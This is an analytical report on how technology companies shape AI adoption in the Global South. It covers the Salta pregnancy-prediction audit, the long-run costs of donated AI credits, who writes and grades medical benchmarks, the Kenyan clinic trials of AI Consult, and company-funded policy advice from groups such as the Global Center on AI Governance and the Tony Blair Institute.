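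LIAA, an applied AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires, checked the method from the Microsoft developer's description, without access to the live system. LIAA's *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019) explains the main technical error. Relatively few girls in the data had been pregnant, so the developer used a standard technique to create near-copies of their records. But he did this before dividing the data into training and test sets, so near-copies of the same girl's record could end up in both. The model then scored well on the test because it had been trained on records nearly identical to some of the test records.

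An invented example shows how likely this is. Suppose the program makes nine near-copies of one girl's record and sends each of the ten records to the test set with a probability of 20%. The chance that at least one lands on each side is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 89%

The test would therefore be contaminated for nearly every girl in the smaller group. LIAA concluded that nobody could know the system's true accuracy.

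Better testing would not have fixed the model. The survey recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant, so at best the model could estimate her present or past status. To predict pregnancies five years ahead, the developer needed data on girls from five years before they became pregnant. LIAA also expected families to hide some pregnancies and secretly end others, which would make the records less reliable and could make pregnancy look more common in some social groups than it was.

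Varon and Peña (2021) report that the system still spread to three other Argentine provinces and Colombia. In September 2019, more than a year after LIAA first published its criticism, Brazil's Ministry of Citizenship signed a six-month agreement with Microsoft that cited the "experience and intelligence gained" in Salta. Neither side paid the other, and each covered its own costs. Microsoft accepted no responsibility for losses, or for the quality or legality of the data. When Varon and Peña asked about results, the ministry had no information on the margin of error and said it was not using the technology.

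Those were Brazil's terms, and Salta's may have been different, but they show why "free" is an incomplete description of an agreement. The Brazilian government provided officials' time and took on the risk of harm to the families in its welfare databases.

The Salta project ended after the 2019 elections, when a new provincial administration cancelled it along with other programmes. Balmaceda and colleagues attribute the cancellation to the change of government, not to the critics. The audit left a public record, which is rare. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across the Global South in a decade. Microsoft's developer deserves some credit for the public record, because LIAA could not have found his mistake without his published method.

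### A health ministry after three years of credits

Suppose a health ministry receives three years of free credits for an assistant that helps nurses look up treatment guidelines. By the third year, the assistant has 10,000 users, who each ask 20 questions a day, 250 working days a year. A typical question, sent with the relevant page of the guidelines, is 3,000 tokens long (tokens are pieces of text, usually a little shorter than an English word), and the answer is 500 tokens.

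The ministry, its usage and its other costs are invented. The model prices, $1.25 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, are those OpenAI published when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. A real ministry would need to use the prices in effect on the day it signs.

cost per question = (3,000 × $1.25 + 500 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.00875

questions per year = 10,000 × 20 × 250 = 50 million

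model bill = 50 million × $0.00875 = $437,500

The ministry also employs six people to run the service, at $30,000 each, and spends $60,000 on servers for the app and its records. It pays $240,000 a year while the credits last and $677,500 in the fourth year, nearly three times as much. As a rough check, ChatGPT Go cost up to $5 a month in October 2025, so subscriptions for 10,000 nurses would cost up to $600,000 a year, although personal accounts are unsuitable for patient records.

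This bill can look small during a pilot. With 1,000 nurses, the model would cost $43,750 a year, which a ministry might find in a training budget. The model would cost ten times as much in a national programme, and successful pilots are the most likely to go national.

The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption changed | Model bill | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $437,500 | $677,500 |
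| Nurses ask 5 questions a day | $109,375 | $349,375 |
| Model prices fall by half | $218,750 | $458,750 |
| Staff costs double | $437,500 | $857,500 |
| The model uses 3,000 tokens to answer | $1,687,500 | $1,927,500 |
| Each question sends 30,000 tokens | $2,125,000 | $2,365,000 |

The cost after the credits end depends on the amount of text the model processes per question. Software designers can increase that amount tenfold by sending a whole guideline with each question instead of one page. Switching to a model that reasons at length before answering can have a similar effect, because companies usually charge for the reasoning as output. Many African languages also need more tokens than English for the same sentence. Free credits give engineers little reason to save tokens, so the ministry should track tokens per question from the first month.

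The ministry could instead run an open-weight model on rented chips. Suppose eight chips can handle the load at $2.50 an hour each, and the ministry needs two more engineers:

8 × $2.50 × 8,760 hours + $60,000 + $240,000 = $475,200

This is about $200,000 a year cheaper than the hosted service, but only because the nurses ask so many questions. The chips cost the same whether or not anyone is using them, so the hosted model would be cheaper if each nurse asked fewer than about 11 questions a day. If the ministry sent 30,000 tokens with each question, it would probably need more chips.

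Switching suppliers also costs about $243,000. Adapting the software takes $30,000 worth of developers' time. Having two clinicians each check 2,000 of the new model's answers, at $10 a check, costs $40,000. A short retraining session for 10,000 nurses costs $100,000, and running both models for two months adds about $73,000.

If a rival's model costs 40% less, the ministry saves $175,000 a year and recovers the cost of switching in about 17 months. If the rival is only 10% cheaper, recovering that cost takes five and a half years, and a sensible ministry would keep its present supplier. That supplier can therefore charge somewhat more than its rivals without losing the ministry as a customer.

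Retraining is the largest cost of switching, and the ministry can avoid most of it. If nurses use the ministry's own app, with the model running behind it, they may hardly notice when the model changes. Without retraining, switching costs $143,000, which the 40% saving covers in ten months.

### The case for taking the credits anyway

Defenders of these gifts can point to how quickly prices have fallen. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 at $30 per million tokens sent and $60 per million received. At those prices, the hypothetical ministry would have paid $6 million a year, about 14 times the GPT-5 bill, for a weaker model. By the time a ministry's three years of credits run out, the service may cost much less.

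A ministry should not count on falling token prices to lower its bill once donated credits run out. Newer models often use more tokens, so an answer may not get cheaper even when each token does, and a supplier can retire the cheap model the ministry has tested. But a ministry satisfied with today's quality will probably be able to buy it for less later, as long as it is free to change models.

That freedom depends mainly on how the system is designed. The ministry should keep its guidelines, instructions and records of past questions in ordinary formats on its own systems, along with the test questions it used to approve the first model. It can then run a rival or open-weight model on the same test questions and compare the results. A yearly trial would cost little compared with the bills above and would show whether the ministry could really leave.

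The strongest reply to the charge that donations create dependence is that patients and pupils need help now. OpenAI puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortage of health workers at about 5.6 million. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, points out that Horizon 1000 came roughly a year after the Trump administration shut down the American aid agency USAID. According to allAfrica, the Gates Foundation argues that there is only a short time to influence who benefits from AI, and how soon. Donors have an interest in presenting the need as urgent, but a fully independent system in 2030 would not help patients who get the wrong treatment this year.

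This reply depends on the tools working. A nurse who finds the right guideline faster may treat more patients correctly, but a wrong answer that sounds certain could do harm. While the assistant is free, the ministry should compare treatment errors in clinics that have it with errors in similar clinics that do not.

Schools can make the same comparison with test scores, as long as the classes without the tool get as much teaching time as the classes with it. Otherwise, a gain that seems to come from the software could be due to extra lessons.

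If patients get better care, they have benefited even if the service later ends. A ministry that cannot afford the fourth year could still reasonably accept three years of better treatment, as long as its clinics can go back to working without the tool. The ministry would therefore need to keep printing the guidelines and teaching new nurses to use them while the assistant is free.

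## Benchmarks and technical standards: who writes the tests

A ministry should test a donated AI assistant before adopting it, and will usually use an existing test rather than write its own. A good medical benchmark needs hundreds of people to write questions and mark answers, and the organisations that can afford to pay them include the companies whose models will be tested.

### How a benchmark becomes a standard

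A benchmark usually starts as a paper with a set of questions, a scoring rule and a table of results. Other researchers then run their own systems on it, because reviewers want a comparison they recognise. A funder may name it in a call for proposals, which saves its staff from judging a different test for every applicant. If a procurement office copies a minimum score into a tender, suppliers must take the test to compete, and the benchmark has become a de facto standard. This has happened in face recognition, where suppliers advertise their results in tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and some government tenders ask for those results.

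*AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a medical benchmark for Africa that is partway to becoming a standard. It won a social-impact award at a leading language-technology conference in 2025, and other researchers have begun to use it. *KGARevion* (2024) tests an AI agent for biomedical questions on it, and argues that the agent's model could not have seen the questions because they came from sources that were not online. That argument gets weaker with every new model, since the questions are now public. These uses are in research, and it would be a new step for a health ministry to include AfriMed-QA in a tender.

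Whoever writes a benchmark decides what tasks it includes, in which languages, who marks the answers and what counts as a pass. The mix of languages can determine which model scores higher. Suppose a hypothetical model A answers 90% of English questions and 50% of Swahili questions correctly, while model B answers 80% and 65%. If 80% of the questions are in English and the rest in Swahili, A scores 82% and B scores 77%. If the questions are split evenly, A scores 70% and B scores 72.5%. A scores higher whenever English makes up more than 60% of the test.

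### AfriMed-QA

Researchers from the health-technology company Intron, Google Research, the Masakhane network and several universities built AfriMed-QA, a benchmark of 15,275 English questions from 621 contributors in 16 countries. Google has credited PATH, a global health nonprofit, and the Gates Foundation with supporting the project. About 4,000 of the questions are multiple-choice exam questions, which contributors had to take from African sources, and 10,000 are questions that a patient might ask. Contributors earned between $5 and $100 an hour, depending on the task and their expertise.

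Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 models, including Google's. OpenAI's GPT-4o came first, with 79% on the experts' multiple-choice questions, and Google's small Gemma-2B came last, with 17%. This ranking should ease suspicions that Google Research designed the test to favor Google's models. Gemma's score is oddly low, because the questions have at most five options and blind guessing should score about 20% or more. The scoring program may have been unable to read some of Gemma's answers. It had that problem when models explained their choices, and they scored lower with explanations than without.

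The results also show why African tests are worth paying for. GPT-4o scored almost nine points lower on the experts' questions than on MedQA, a benchmark based on the American medical licensing exam. Diseases, available drugs and the stage at which patients first see a doctor differ between countries. But models did relatively well on questions that mentioned African places, which Olatunji and colleagues call counter-intuitive. Some of the gap may therefore have causes unrelated to Africa. West Africa supplied more than 60% of the experts' multiple-choice questions, so a Kenyan ministry should check how many came from a health system like its own.

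Non-clinicians rated the answers to patients' questions for relevance, helpfulness and local fit, but not for correctness. They preferred the models' answers to the clinicians', which were shorter. A ministry could easily mistake that preference for evidence that the models' answers were correct.

A pass mark can also determine what kind of product a ministry buys. Most of the models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored between 40% and 60%, while the best large ones scored over 75%. A tender with a 70% pass mark would have ruled out nearly every model a clinic could run on its own computer. Small models have improved a great deal since 2024, but a ministry should still check which suppliers a proposed pass mark would exclude.

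### How a different grader reverses the ranking

AfriMed-QA also has short-answer questions, which three automatic methods marked by comparing each answer with a reference answer. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words, ROUGE-Lsum measures how much of the wording overlaps, and QuestEval generates questions from the texts and checks whether the answers agree. These are the results for four OpenAI models:

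| Model | Multiple choice | BERTScore | ROUGE-Lsum | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3% | 0.8825 | 0.2519 | 0.4959 |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 0.8727 | 0.2054 | 0.4868 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.8% | 0.8808 | 0.2311 | 0.4946 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.3% | 0.8813 | 0.2452 | 0.5072 |

BERTScore ranks GPT-4o ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo by only 0.0012, which is close to a tie, and QuestEval reverses the order on the same questions and answers. More worryingly, GPT-3.5 Turbo trails GPT-4 by 19 points on multiple choice but beats it on all three measures of short answers. A ministry that used QuestEval alone would have bought the model that was weakest at medicine of the four.

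Olatunji and colleagues concluded that no single automatic measure reliably shows whether a medical answer is correct and complete, and they left that judgement to clinicians. Clinicians cost far more than software, which is one reason many benchmarks now use another AI model to grade answers.

### HealthBench and the clinics in Nairobi

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, OpenAI developed the benchmark's 5,000 health conversations with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics listing what a good answer should include or avoid, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks each answer against its rubric. OpenAI paid for the test, supplied the grader and entered its own models, and its o3 model ranked first at launch.

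The physicians' rubrics limit how much the grader can favour related models, and because the benchmark is open, anyone can rerun it with a different grader. The best models' average scores doubled in a year, but their scores were a third lower when based on their worst answers instead of their average ones. Companies will probably advertise the average, although clinics should care more about the worst answers.

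A test in real clinics is better evidence than any set of written conversations. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with colleagues who did not, across 15 clinics and nearly 40,000 visits. (The abstract gives 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

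OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated a sample of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI, so they could not have favoured OpenAI on purpose. When OpenAI's own model, GPT-4.1, did the rating instead, it found 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Both reductions were larger than the physicians found, so OpenAI would have reported a greater benefit from its product if it had used only GPT-4.1 as the grader. To its credit, it published both sets of results and led with the physicians' figures.

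The study's main weakness is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, and fuller notes can make the same care look better. The largest improvement was in taking the patient's history, where errors fell by 32%. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

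PATH (2025) launched a randomised trial of the same tool that March to test whether it improved care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 9,691 patients. No author lists OpenAI as an employer, though three had worked on the earlier study. Six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

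After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was only large enough to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit is still possible. As in the OpenAI study, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and treatment plans.

The two results can both be right. In the OpenAI study, Penda coached clinicians and showed them how often they left a red alert unresolved. The trial added no such incentives. But a ministry that has read only the OpenAI study would expect healthier patients, and that study came out a year earlier. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that *Time* magazine covered the 2025 findings and the development sector took notice.

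Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the tool did not have to pass an official device test. The trial's physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Agweyu and colleagues had not set a safety threshold in advance. Without a regulator, the clinic or its supplier may have to decide whether 4% is acceptable.

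### A public test with the same conflict

Governments that write benchmarks can have a stake in the results too. AI Singapore, a national research programme, publishes SEA-HELM, a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. *SEA-HELM* (Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese that cover cultural knowledge and safety as well as ordinary language tasks. AI Singapore also makes SEA-LION, a family of models that appears on the SEA-HELM leaderboard. Several SEA-LION models are adapted from Google's Gemma, and Google has worked with AI Singapore on language data for the region.

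The 2025 version's conversation test used GPT-4, a model from the American company OpenAI, to judge which of two Thai answers was better. That may work well enough, but a buyer should ask how often Thai speakers agree with GPT-4's judgments, because agreement in English would not establish agreement in Thai.

### The formal route

Formal standards take longer. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42. National standards bodies nominate experts, who draft the text in working groups. Each national body then votes, with advice from a mirror committee of local companies, academics and officials that follows the international work. A draft generally passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

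National standards bodies such as the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) and the Kenya Bureau of Standards (KEBS) can adopt an international standard as it is, change it or write their own. BIS has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as an Indian standard, and KEBS circulated a draft code of practice for AI applications in 2024. Such standards are usually voluntary until a regulator or a tender refers to them. World Trade Organization rules encourage regulators to do so, because members must base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

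Every country has one vote in ISO and the IEC, but the experts in the working groups settle most of the wording before anyone votes. ISO and the IEC do not pay these experts. Their employers usually do, although ISO sponsors some travel from developing countries. If a lecturer in Nairobi spent 30 days a year on committee work, at $150 a day, and made two trips at $3,000 each, her university would pay $10,500 a year. A large technology company can easily afford to have several employees do the same work.

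Company money enters standards work mostly as salaries, which are legal and don't appear in lists of grants. The public page of SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI standards, lists the countries that take part but not who pays each expert. A national mirror committee could fix this locally by publishing who employs its members and who pays for their travel.

Certification raises costs further. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that nearly all ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, and the recognised bodies that accredit them, are in the North. India's accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its system. A tender that required a certificate could therefore favour a large foreign supplier over a Kenyan start-up, even though the certificate does not show that a supplier's product works.

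### What companies promised in New Delhi

In February 2026, companies promised to do more of this testing themselves. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced their pledges, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the opening of the India AI Impact Summit, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). *The Big Picture* (2026), a summary by the consultancy The Asia Group, lists 11 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

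The commitments are voluntary. Under the first, companies will publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that the ministry wants this evidence for policy on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, according to Nolan's (2026) *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, companies will strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South.

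The Asia Group says the usage data is due by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, but gives no deadline for the language tests. It also mentions no number of languages, minimum score or outside evaluator. A company could keep its promise on language tests by adding one translated test in Hindi.

Company influence may be one reason for such soft terms. Chinasa Okolo told the AI Now Institute before the summit that someone from a company such as Google, Meta or OpenAI is always present in the policy forums she attends. But their presence doesn't show that they influenced the terms, and governments had their own reasons to avoid strict commitments. The American delegation came to New Delhi to argue against global governance of AI, and the summit's declaration, which dozens of countries adopted, is also non-binding. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there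 were any commitments at all.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome the language pledge but doubt the tests that companies now use. They cite a Microsoft Research survey of these tests, which found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating existing tests into Hindi does not solve the problem, because a health test written for rich countries may barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India. They also object that some companies choose which outside researchers get access, and they want evaluators to be independent and companies to publish their results.

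The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a reporting scheme that began with the G7 countries. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, organisations can submit reports at any time, the OECD publishes them, and its next review will use those received by 1 September 2026. Little follow-up on the language pledge is visible so far. A useful report would name each language, the test used and the score, even when the score is poor.

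### When company involvement is a problem

Without companies, many of these tests would not exist. OpenAI paid for a clinic study that Penda would have struggled to fund alone. Companies also have engineers who can run thousands of tests, and companies can examine models before release, which outsiders usually cannot. Their benchmarks can also draw on local knowledge. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, developed the Samiksha tests with community health workers in India, who explained which words people use for their symptoms and how long they want answers to be. Anthropic plans to release health, education and farming benchmarks through its partnership with the Gates Foundation, including tests of its own models.

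Company involvement in a benchmark becomes a problem when nobody outside the company controls either the questions or the scoring. The company can then drop a question its model fails, pick a sympathetic grader or publish results only for the languages in which the model does well. It may do none of these things, but a buyer cannot tell. Outside control of the scoring is especially valuable because outside scorers can also report that the questions are poor.

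| Test | Main organisations | Did they have a model in it? | Who judged the answers or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMed-QA | Intron, Google Research, universities | Yes, Google | Software, with clinicians and other raters for a sample |
| HealthBench | OpenAI | Yes | OpenAI's model, using physicians' rubrics |
| 2025 clinic study | Penda Health and OpenAI | Yes, OpenAI | Physicians chosen by OpenAI |
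| 2026 clinic trial | PATH, Kenyan researchers, Penda Health | No, though Penda built the tool | Six Kenyan physicians |
| SEA-HELM | AI Singapore | Yes | Software, and OpenAI's model for conversations |

A company that wants people to trust its benchmark can pay a university to write several hundred extra questions and keep them secret, since published questions may end up in models' training data. The university then runs every model itself and publishes the scores whatever they are. Olatunji and colleagues recommend AfriMed-QA for both testing and fine-tuning, but its questions can't fairly test a model that was fine-tuned on them.

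A ministry can also write a small test of its own. India has gone further and launched BODH, a public platform for checking AI models against health data. For a smaller country, 300 questions from its own clinics, marked by its own doctors, would be a good start. If a model gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 300) ≈ 4.5 percentage points

That is precise enough to reject a model that fails in the local language, but not to distinguish between two good models that score 80% and 82%. The ministry can choose between those based on price and privacy.

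## Funded policy advice and training for regulators

Drafting AI rules takes specialist lawyers and engineers, and few governments in the Global South employ enough of them. Technology companies will pay for this help, often by funding a think tank or research centre that writes the model law, report or training course officials receive. According to TechTrendsKE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*, few African public administrations have specialised AI audit units. Building them will take sustained budgets, and short training cycles cannot replace those. Until regulators have such budgets, they have good reason to accept free courses, as long as they know how much influence the company had over the content.

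### Five questions about a funded adviser

A regulator receiving funded policy advice should first ask who chose the research question. Suppose a company pays for a paper on how African countries can make it easier to move data across borders. An honest researcher can answer that question well without discussing whether some data should stay in the country. Officials then get a good answer to the company's question, which may not be the one they need answered. The terms of reference will show whether this has happened, and regulators can avoid the problem by writing the question themselves.

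A regulator that receives funded advice should ask who saw the drafts. A funder may improve a draft by correcting factual errors, but if its approval is required, it can also remove findings. The adviser can keep a log of the funder's comments and how each was handled. If a company asked for 40 changes and the adviser made 35, readers could use the log to check whether those changes corrected spelling or altered the findings.

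Ownership of the text matters because the owner decides whether to publish it. A regulator needs the right to edit a training manual, translate it and show it to critics, but may need the company's permission if the company owns the manual.

When a company funds training for the officials who regulate it, it creates a conflict of interest that would not arise if it paid to train nurses. For example, a course on impact assessments teaches inspectors what a good assessment looks like. If a company helped to design the course, inspectors who took it may later judge that company's own assessments to be good.

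Finally, the regulator should check how the adviser discloses its funding. The funder's name and the amount should appear on the document itself, because an official who reads a model law is unlikely to look up the annual report of the organisation that wrote it.

### The Global Center on AI Governance

The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) provides enough detail to apply these questions to a real adviser. The Center is a research organisation with a team of 13 and close ties to South African universities. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign office fund its newer hub on AI safety and its flagship projects, an observatory on responsible AI in Africa and a global index that compares countries' AI governance.

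Staff at the Global Center on AI Governance already help to write policy. The Center says in its report for the previous year that its chief executive, Rachel Adams, co-led the drafting of the African Union's AI strategy, and that its executive director, Fola Adeleke, sat on the committee that developed Nigeria's. Both joined the working group for South Africa's strategy, in which Adeleke chairs the workstream on trust and regulation. Governments presumably chose them for their expertise, but a company that commissions the Center is paying an organisation whose leaders are unusually close to the drafting of policy.

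In 2025 Google commissioned the Center to write model frameworks for data standardisation, ethical AI testing environments, cross-border data protection cooperation and regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The Center also designed a training toolkit and playbook for African data protection authorities, covering AI accountability, impact assessments, monitoring and dispute resolution.

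At least one authority, South Africa's Information Regulator, has probably used this material. In July 2025 the Center published a training playbook as a pilot for the regulator, and the annual report includes a photograph of a Center researcher opening a training session for the regulator in Johannesburg. The Center does not explicitly link the pilot to Google's commission, but the two match in subject, audience and year.

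If so, Google paid to train a body that regulates it. The Information Regulator's *2025/2026 Strategic Plan* (2025) describes an independent authority that enforces the law on private as well as public bodies. Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2025 Q3* (2025), a South African legal bulletin, reports that the regulator had "finally published" an enforcement notice against Meta's WhatsApp, which had required users to accept a revised privacy policy. The notice is reassuring evidence that the regulator will confront large companies, but it doesn't show whether the training influenced the regulator, because Google did not own WhatsApp and "finally" suggests that the regulator had made its decision some time before.

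### What Google and Meta got for their money

The topics Google chose overlap with what it asks of governments. Connecting Africa's *Google puts forward policy blueprint for AI in Africa* reports that the company wants policies on cross-border data transfers, risk-based AI rules and the use of internationally accepted standards. A model framework for cross-border cooperation could help Google by making transfers easier, but it could also work against the company by helping the authorities in Kenya and Ghana investigate it together.

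Readers would need the text of the model frameworks to tell which is the case, but the Center's list of research reports for the year includes none of them. The list also omits a cloud policy white paper that the annual report mentions in its heading for the Google work. The paper may be unfinished, or Google may have kept it. Because Google sells cloud services, the brief, drafts and ownership of this paper matter more than those of the other documents.

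Meta's commission is easier to judge because the resulting report is public. The company's public policy team for Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye requested the Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* (2026), a 54-page report by a working group of experts. The group included the philosopher Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who chaired the group that drafted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

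The experts group national strategies by whether state security, innovation, rights or development drives them. They recommend "flexible alignment", meaning cooperation through standards and shared mechanisms that reduce fragmentation. Meta would welcome less fragmentation because each different national rule adds to its costs, and so would a small Kenyan firm that wants to sell in Uganda.

Other parts of the report are less convenient for Meta. The experts treat demands for accountability and robust auditing as central, and they link the concentration of cloud services to questions about sovereignty. They also take up the African Union's idea of data justice, which concerns who is visible, represented or discriminated against through the use of data. The executive summary does not mention open-source AI, which Meta has promoted heavily in the region.

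Meta had earlier paid for a study closer to its own interests, the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI in Africa*. This landscape study recommends supporting "sustainable and fair open-source projects", and two of the three policy briefs that came with it are about open-source AI. Meta stood to gain if governments favoured open models, because its best-known AI product at the time was Llama, a family of models that anyone could download. Many African researchers also favour open models.

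Meta has paid several organisations for reports on similar subjects. It commissioned the Linux Foundation's *The Value of AI for Africa, the Middle East, and Türkiye* (2025) and Public First's *Accelerating Digital Transformation* (2026), which estimates the economic value of open-source AI to sub-Saharan Africa at $23 billion. Meta's regional vice-president for public policy has also made the case for open-source AI on a panel whose members agreed on the need for "enabling rather than restrictive frameworks", according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #67 Open-source AI as a Catalyst for Africa’s Digital Economy*. A minister who finds the same advice in several of these reports may think the organisations reached it independently, so an official preparing the minister's briefing should note that Meta paid for them.

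### Partners, funders and independence

The Center discloses both commissions in its annual report but lists Google and Meta under "Partners", alongside universities and nonprofits. The separate list of "Funders" includes the Canadian and British public bodies, the Gates Foundation, Luminate, the German aid agency GIZ and South Africa's science department. An official who checked only the list of funders would conclude that no technology company had paid the Center. The report omits how much each commission was worth, who saw drafts and who owns the texts.

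The lists may have an innocent explanation, since some organisations count only grants as funding and treat fees for commissioned work as income from clients. But the Global Center on AI Governance listed Meta as both a partner and a funder the year before, when Meta had also commissioned research. The Center has since moved the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, from its funders to its partners as well, so it may have changed its categories. A third list, of clients, would clear this up, especially if it included the amounts.

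The web page for the landscape study, the Global Center on AI Governance's *The State of AI in Africa*, introduces it as work the Center did "through the African Observatory on Responsible AI", which Canada and Britain fund. A reader who stops there could also credit the wrong funder for this study.

In the annual report, Adams calls the Global Center on AI Governance "rigorous, independent, globally connected" and writes that the future of AI cannot be left to those with the greatest technological power. Its *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input for the Global Dialogue* warns that AI may end up benefiting a handful of powerful states and actors. These statements are some evidence of independence, since a company is unlikely to have asked for them, but what the Center's researchers publish about their own clients is better evidence.

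One of them, Ayantola Alayande, has criticised Anthropic's partnership with Rwanda. He told iAfrica that it "looks like a good deal" but was an easy way for Anthropic to get somebody else to absorb the cost of adoption. That was a fair point to raise, but he risked little by raising it because Anthropic is not on either of the Center's lists. A better example is an article on the security risks of open-source AI models that another researcher, Samuel Segun, published in February 2025, two months before the open-source briefs that Meta had commissioned came out. The Center would probably have held his article back if it had been afraid of Meta.

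The Center's governance is weaker than its publishing record. Two of the four members of its new international advisory board work for technology companies. One is a vice-president of the software company SAS, and the other, Ololade Shyllon, leads Meta's privacy and data protection advocacy in the region that the alignment report covers. Shyllon is a human rights lawyer who led the drafting of regional norms for the African Union, so she is well qualified to advise. She would still have to recuse herself whenever the Center discussed Meta, and the annual report mentions no rule requiring this. Adams and Adeleke hold two of the three seats on the board of directors, which leaves one outside director to object to a commission.

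The evidence shows that both companies contributed content, if a text that a company commissions counts as the company's content. Counting it this way favors the critics, because the Center's own researchers did the writing. Nobody has yet shown that a regulator or government used this content in its guidance or policy.

In South Africa, the Center plans to keep working closely with the government on the national AI strategy and to host, in partnership with Google, a series of events on the priorities that should shape the country's AI policy. It would then be advising the policy's drafters while running a forum with a company that has a stake in the draft. The government could reduce the risk of undue influence with little effort. It could publish the events' guest lists and notes, so that anyone could trace wording in the policy back to an event, and ask Google's rivals and critics the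 same questions.

### The Tony Blair Institute and Larry Ellison

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, founded by the former British prime minister, works on a much larger scale. It has more than 900 staff and works in at least 45 countries. *Inside the Tony Blair Institute* (Geoghegan and Bulman, 2025) reports that the Larry Ellison Foundation has given or pledged the institute at least £257 million since 2021. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells databases and cloud services to governments.

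Lighthouse Reports' *Blair and the Billionaire* (2025) gives the amounts in dollars: 130 million between 2021 and 2023, and 218 million pledged since. The total, 348 million dollars, is the same money as the £257 million, so nobody should add the two. The institute's turnover in 2023 was 145.3 million dollars. If the first 130 million arrived evenly over three years, the foundation's share of that year's turnover was about:

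130 ÷ 3 ÷ 145.3 ≈ 30%

The institute describes Ellison as one of many major funders, which is compatible with a 30% share of its funding. But his money helped it grow from 200 staff to nearly 1,000, and it would have to lay off many of them if he stopped giving.

The investigative newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale spent four months interviewing 29 current and former staff of the institute. More than a dozen of them had advised governments or drafted policy recommendations across nine countries in the Global South. Some described the institute as a "sales engine" for Oracle. They recalled joint retreats and regular calls with Oracle, and said Oracle employees booked meetings with them to "scope out opportunities". One senior figure, Awo Ablo, joined the boards of both organisations. A former employee worried that governments would become locked into Oracle's cloud services,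 which were free at first but would cost money later.

The institute's spokesperson told the reporters that it "does not advocate for Oracle's commercial interests", or for those of any other technology provider. The spokesperson said the institute and Oracle are separate entities that collaborate to support some of the world's poorest countries. The institute also said that governments alone choose their suppliers and that it stays out of procurement. Its chief policy strategist, Benedict Macon-Cooney, has said there is no conflict of interest and donations are ringfenced. Geoghegan and Bulman write that there is "no suggestion of illegality". Neither Oracle nor the foundation commented on the allegations.

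Ringfencing offers limited protection because it requires the institute to spend a donation only on an agreed purpose. If that purpose is advice on government technology, the money must go to a subject in which the donor's company has an interest.

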